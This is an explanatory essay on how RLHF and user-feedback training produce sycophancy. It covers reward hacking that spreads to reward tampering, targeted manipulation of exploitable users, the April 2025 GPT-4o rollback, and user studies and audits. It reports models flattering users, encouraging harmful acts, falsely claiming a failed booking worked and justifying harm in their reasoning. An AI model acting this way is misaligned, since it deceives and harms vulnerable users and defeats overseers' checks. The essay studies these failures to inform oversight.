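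Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses on how far they agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In Anthropic's data, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in the Community Alignment dataset. Much of the margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But it also depends a good deal on who votes and on what. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

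Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That seems a fair description of the raters, but training can amplify a weak preference. Excluding ties, Anthropic's labellers chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses about 0.35 points higher, and with β = 0.1, the ideal policy would write that response 35 times as often as the other.

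AI feedback can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an LLM judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised these values or played them down. Emphasising them produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Putting a matching user profile in the prompt raised it by 7 points across 14 finished models, without further training.

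### Calibration and lost skills

Calibration matters for policies as well as reward models. A policy is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated, but that RLHF models may lose this calibration because training skews their probabilities towards the more likely answers.

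A policy can become overconfident even if every reward is correct. Suppose that on some type of question, the policy gives its favourite answer 70% of the time, that answer is right 70% of the time, and the only other answer is right the remaining 30%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the favourite earns 0.4 more on average. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy then gives the favourite 99% of the time, although it is still right only 70% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to verifiable rewards, so replacing human preferences with automatic checks is no reason to expect the problem to go away.

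It is unclear whether the effect on calibration persists in current models. The survey appeared in April 2024, before long training runs on verifiable rewards became common, and it relies on even older evidence. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence in words, which may not match its probabilities. The older result is a good reason to measure calibration again in today's chatbots.

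The evidence on lost skills, often called the alignment tax, is slightly more recent. *RLHF Deciphered* describes mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, as substantially effective. In later experiments with 8-billion-parameter policies, Malik and colleagues' well-matched PPO runs raised the average score on standard tests by 5 to 7 points, but Lai and colleagues' best policy slipped slightly on such tests while it improved in conversation. So the loss can be avoided, at least on average, but it still occurs. Neither experiment shows how much skill the largest models lose.

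### Can cheating on one task spread to others?

A policy that learns to score well without doing its task may also learn to cheat in other ways. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes a study in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in settings where the models could easily find ways to cheat. Some of what the models learned carried over to more serious cheating, including tampering with their own reward, and standard safety training didn't prevent it.

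MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in production training environments caused misbehaviour both on safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks, in which the model acts for the user instead of just replying. Several countermeasures worked, including more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt tells the model that the exploit is allowed. Varied training presumably helps because good behaviour learned on one kind of prompt doesn't carry over to every other kind. That would be a problem for RLHF, since much preference data consists of chat. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that both studies used closed models and gave few training details, so others can't easily check how general the results are.

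One experiment used 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model advised simulated users, and its reward was another language model's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. Half the users were exploitable, meaning they rewarded advice that would harm them. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained model replies, "Go for it!" Safe answers could also earn high rewards. The researchers measured how much more harmful the responses were for exploitable users than for the others.

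| Setting | How the model could recognise an exploitable user | Correlation between model size and extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chatbot | Character traits stated in the prompt | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice | Writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues changed one element at a time and traced the reversal to features such as the therapist role and the need to infer who was exploitable. Larger models may simply be better at picking up hints.

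Most existing safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful. For the general chatbot, models that had earlier tested as more sycophantic tended to become more harmful (the correlation was −0.87, negative because a higher score means less sycophancy). But more generally capable models also tended to become more harmful (a correlation of +0.90), and 11 models are too few to show which of the two is the better predictor.

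The training algorithm also made a difference. These models learned only from their own responses, so if safety training had made a harmful response very unlikely, they seldom produced it and it seldom earned a reward. Training on text from other sources removed that protection. The experiment is limited because it tested old models without real users. It also measured harm only in the settings where training took place, so it doesn't test whether the harm spreads to other settings.

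### Which training stage is responsible?

Comparing a finished chatbot with a pretrained model mixes up the effects of several training stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, separated them for sycophancy, using three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The figures are percentages of sycophantic responses:

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Final |
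|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Sparing the user's feelings in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
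| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After instruction tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that developers should look at their pretraining and instruction data first.

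The table rules out the idea that sycophancy begins with preference training. But the 92% figure makes preference training's contribution look smaller because it counts everything the pretrained model already did. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of them, more than a third. OLMo 3's largest jump on that test, from 81.8 to 93.5, is hard to attribute to preferences because it came after preference training, when its developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

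These recipes also don't fully test RLHF. All three used DPO or a similar method, without a reward model that keeps scoring new responses, and open recipes rely heavily on AI labels. The instruction data may include responses from a finished chatbot, as AlpacaFarm's did. In that case, the new model picks up whatever effects preference training had on that chatbot, and comparing checkpoints makes these look like effects of instruction tuning.

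Diversity shows a similar pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' poem-writing test, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4% after pretraining to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Typicality bias in the preference pairs can't explain the first drop, which happened before the model was trained on them. The results also depend on how diversity is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that instruction tuning and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole responses.

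Part of the disagreement is about what it means for preference training to be "responsible" for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. They added that a reward model which strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, but this one didn't. Preference training may therefore deserve little blame for creating the behaviour and more for failing to remove it, since it is the stage at which people judge what the model says.

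A cleaner experiment would start from one pretrained model and instruction-tune two copies, one on answers written by people and the other on answers from a finished chatbot. Each copy would then go through three separate runs of preference training, one with the real labels, one with the labels shuffled, and one with the labels reversed wherever the chosen response agreed with a user who was wrong. The shuffled labels would show how much of the change comes from the algorithm and the responses alone. If the corrected labels produced a much less sycophantic policy than the real ones, the preferences would be causing the sycophancy.

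## What happens when a model trained on feedback meets its users?

Unlike paid labellers, who judge a response and move on, chatbot users come back. They rate some of the chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the next version partly on those ratings. The new version then influences what people believe, how they expect a chatbot to treat them and whether they keep using it, which all affect the next round of ratings. Lambert and colleagues warn that such feedback can become complex when a strong optimiser works on a flawed reward. One symptom they mention is that desired abilities come and go over repeated training.

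Suppose 60 out of 100 users prefer agreeable answers and 40 prefer frank ones. The developer trains on their ratings and releases a more agreeable model, and half of the 40 leave. Now 60 of the remaining 80 users, or 75%, prefer agreeable answers, so the next round of ratings favours them more strongly, although nobody has changed their mind. If using the model also leads some of the other 20 to prefer agreeable answers, the share rises further.

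A test on fixed prompts can't detect this loop because every version of the model gets the same questions and is scored by the same standard. The test may show that the model has become more agreeable, if it was designed to measure that, but not that its users have changed or that their next ratings will be different.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. Its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

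OpenAI's early assessment was that each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.1 higher, but with both it scores 0.1 lower. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

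Before the release, offline tests on prepared questions generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than this vague warning and released the new version.

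The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so partly repeated the signal OpenAI had just added to training.

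The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

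OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. In the longer account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each launch and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, try an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI didn't say in either account that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

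OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to publish sycophancy figures when they release models. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. These are the developers' own measurements, and they don't show what happens to users over months.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

The GPT-4o update made the model too agreeable in general, but a model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated several rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, and the researchers kept the conversations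 with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained the model on these conversations with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of preference pairs, and repeated the process with the updated model.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
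| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act the user is considering | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

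At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Exploitable users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied that they made their own decisions. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible, so the model only needs some clue that distinguishes the groups.

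Training can teach a model to harm exploitable users even when they are rare, because a policy can respond differently to each prompt. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and a harmful answer earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful answer earns −0.96 on average and training removes it. If it can, training makes the answer more likely for the 2% without reducing the reward from the rest. Personalisation works in the same way, and Williams and colleagues point out that such a model can look just like one with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

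They tried two kinds of remedy. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into every round, which did little in the therapy setting even at 75% of the training data. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to spot. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed much of the obviously harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed.

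Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harm, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This happened even though the training had not involved any written reasoning.

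The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback isn't realistic. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on longer ones, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to produce much more harm. User feedback was the only reward in the basic runs, whereas OpenAI combined it with several others. The experiment therefore shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in a commercial chatbot. Paid labellers are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response.

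### Which preferences should judge the result?

A user whom a chatbot has encouraged to take drugs may later regret it, but a user who ends up content is a harder case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice really is satisfied in the end, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

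In a second example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one an AI shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth zero, showing him three in a row earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will convert him. Bob wants the system never to do this before he is converted, but afterwards he wants it always to.

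The mathematics alone can't settle which Bob is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the same numbers describe an influence that most parents would welcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Preferences that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
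| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or satisfy them at the later person's expense |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
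| Myopic reward | The current ones, one step at a time | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. The AI could teach Bob something that both versions of him value, but in the original example it has to leave him alone. The initial reward is less safe than it looks. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates.

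Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles the final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. For Bob, that removes even the initial penalty of −100, because a single conspiracy theory converts him and he then approves of having seen it. RLHF also usually optimises one response at a time, which makes it myopic.

This bears on OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon helps when influence raises reward at first but lowers it later. Clickbait is the standard example, since people click on it today and trust the site less tomorrow, and flattery that users eventually tire of would be similar. But with Bob a longer horizon creates the problem, because converting him only brings a gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible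 sets of preferences who can't switch back after changing. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average rating after the change than it could without it, then any sufficiently long horizon makes the change optimal under the real-time reward. Alice would count as a success in a survey of users' satisfaction a year later.

They doubt that any objective will settle the matter but are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

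### What agreement does to people

The evidence from real users is newer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, begin by measuring how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The headline figure, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The rates exclude responses that took no explicit side. On general requests for advice, a typical model took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 questions.

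Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had found the person at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% intervals for the first two measures.

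| | Imagined, varying the tone | Imagined, varying the stated source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
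| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. Whether the replies sounded warm or machine-like did not significantly affect how participants judged the conflict. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

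The last two rows of the table matter most for RLHF because the replies that made people less willing to apologise also got better ratings, so a developer who trains on those ratings would get more of these replies. Users may not notice. Stanford (2026) reported that participants apparently couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, and gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

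The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. Most importantly, the experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because readers often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, a 2026 paper on a related effect, includes a neutral AI and, in two of its studies, an AI that challenges the user.

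In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but raises questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues, replying under the same title, concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect a different amount of agreement from each. This limitation affects the claim that models agree too often more than it affects the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply directly.

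Other studies support parts of the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed topics with an ordinary model or with versions instructed to be objective or sycophantic. They rated the objective version lower than the ordinary model on both satisfaction (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trust (3.73 vs. 4.26). The ordinary model's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic. If a developer made the ordinary model more objective, the new version would probably lose an A/B test against the original.

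But sycophancy can lower users' trust, as María Victoria Carro found in a randomised study from 2024. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) looked at online discussions of ChatGPT, and in about 1.3% of them users complained that constant validation had made its feedback impossible to trust. Other users valued the same validation as support in difficult times. The topic may explain some of these differences, since flattery is presumably easier to spot in an answer users can check than in a judgement about their marriage.

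Warning users seems to do little to reduce the influence of sycophantic AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about real conflicts. A label saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but didn't reliably change its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier experiments, so this isn't an independent replication.

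### How could a developer test the whole loop?

A developer could release a new version to a random group of users, keep another group on the old one for several months, and compare what happens to them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage would not be enough. The developer could ask people weeks later how the advice had turned out, but Alice shows why that isn't enough either. Some measures should therefore not depend on the user's opinion, such as having independent experts check a sample of the advice.

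Harm to a minority can still be hard to see in the averages. Suppose 10% of users normally have some bad outcome, and the new version raises that rate to 20% among a vulnerable 2% of users. The overall rate then rises only from 10% to 10.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the developer would need roughly 350,000 users in each group, or about 200 in each if it knew which users were vulnerable and tested only them. A company with 500 million weekly users has enough for the larger test, but a smaller developer would have to guess in advance who might be vulnerable.

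Even this tests only one turn of the feedback loop. To test the next, the developer would have to train a separate successor on each group's ratings and check whether the two models diverge. That is expensive, and there is an obvious ethical objection to continuing once one group seems to be coming to harm.

Developers also need a record of what each version was trained to do. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents that developers keep updating after release to record what a system optimises for, the assumptions behind that choice, and what has changed since. A report for the April update to GPT-4o might have listed the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its weight, the known risk that users favour agreement, and the result that would trigger a rollback. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no launch test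 for it. An entry like this would have made that gap hard to overlook, though it wouldn't have forced anyone to act on it.

An audit could follow one rule from the written specification to the finished model. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. An auditor would check whether the instructions to labellers explain this rule, whether labellers mark down flattery when a user is wrong, whether the combined reward also penalises it, and whether the finished model avoids it. If the model is still sycophantic, the auditor can see which step failed to apply the rule. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users skip the first two steps, because nobody gives users instructions. In April 2025 the step that failed seems to have been the combined reward, which tests of the finished model don't examine separately.

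### What outsiders can check in 2026

Outsiders can read the published specifications and test whether the models follow them. Cheng and colleagues measured 11 models without access to their training data, and they suggest that regulators could require such tests before release. Researchers can also use their own chatbots to run experiments on users, and can examine every training stage of the few models whose developers publish all the stages.

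Outside researchers generally can't see the instructions to labellers, the weights on the different rewards or the results of A/B tests for the leading commercial models. They also can't easily find behaviour aimed at a small group of users. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, an LLM judge could recognise the most blatant manipulation, but only in conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has.

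Developers defend this secrecy mainly by citing competition and safety. OpenAI gave both reasons in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for withholding details of the training method. The competitive argument is reasonable for preference data that cost millions, but much weaker for the results of a sycophancy test. Users' conversations also have to stay private. Developers could still show the material to an auditor in confidence, as Casper and colleagues suggested in 2023. The public knows about the rewards behind the April update only from OpenAI's own accounts, which it published only after the update had failed. Those accounts omit the weight given to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the figures from the A/B test.
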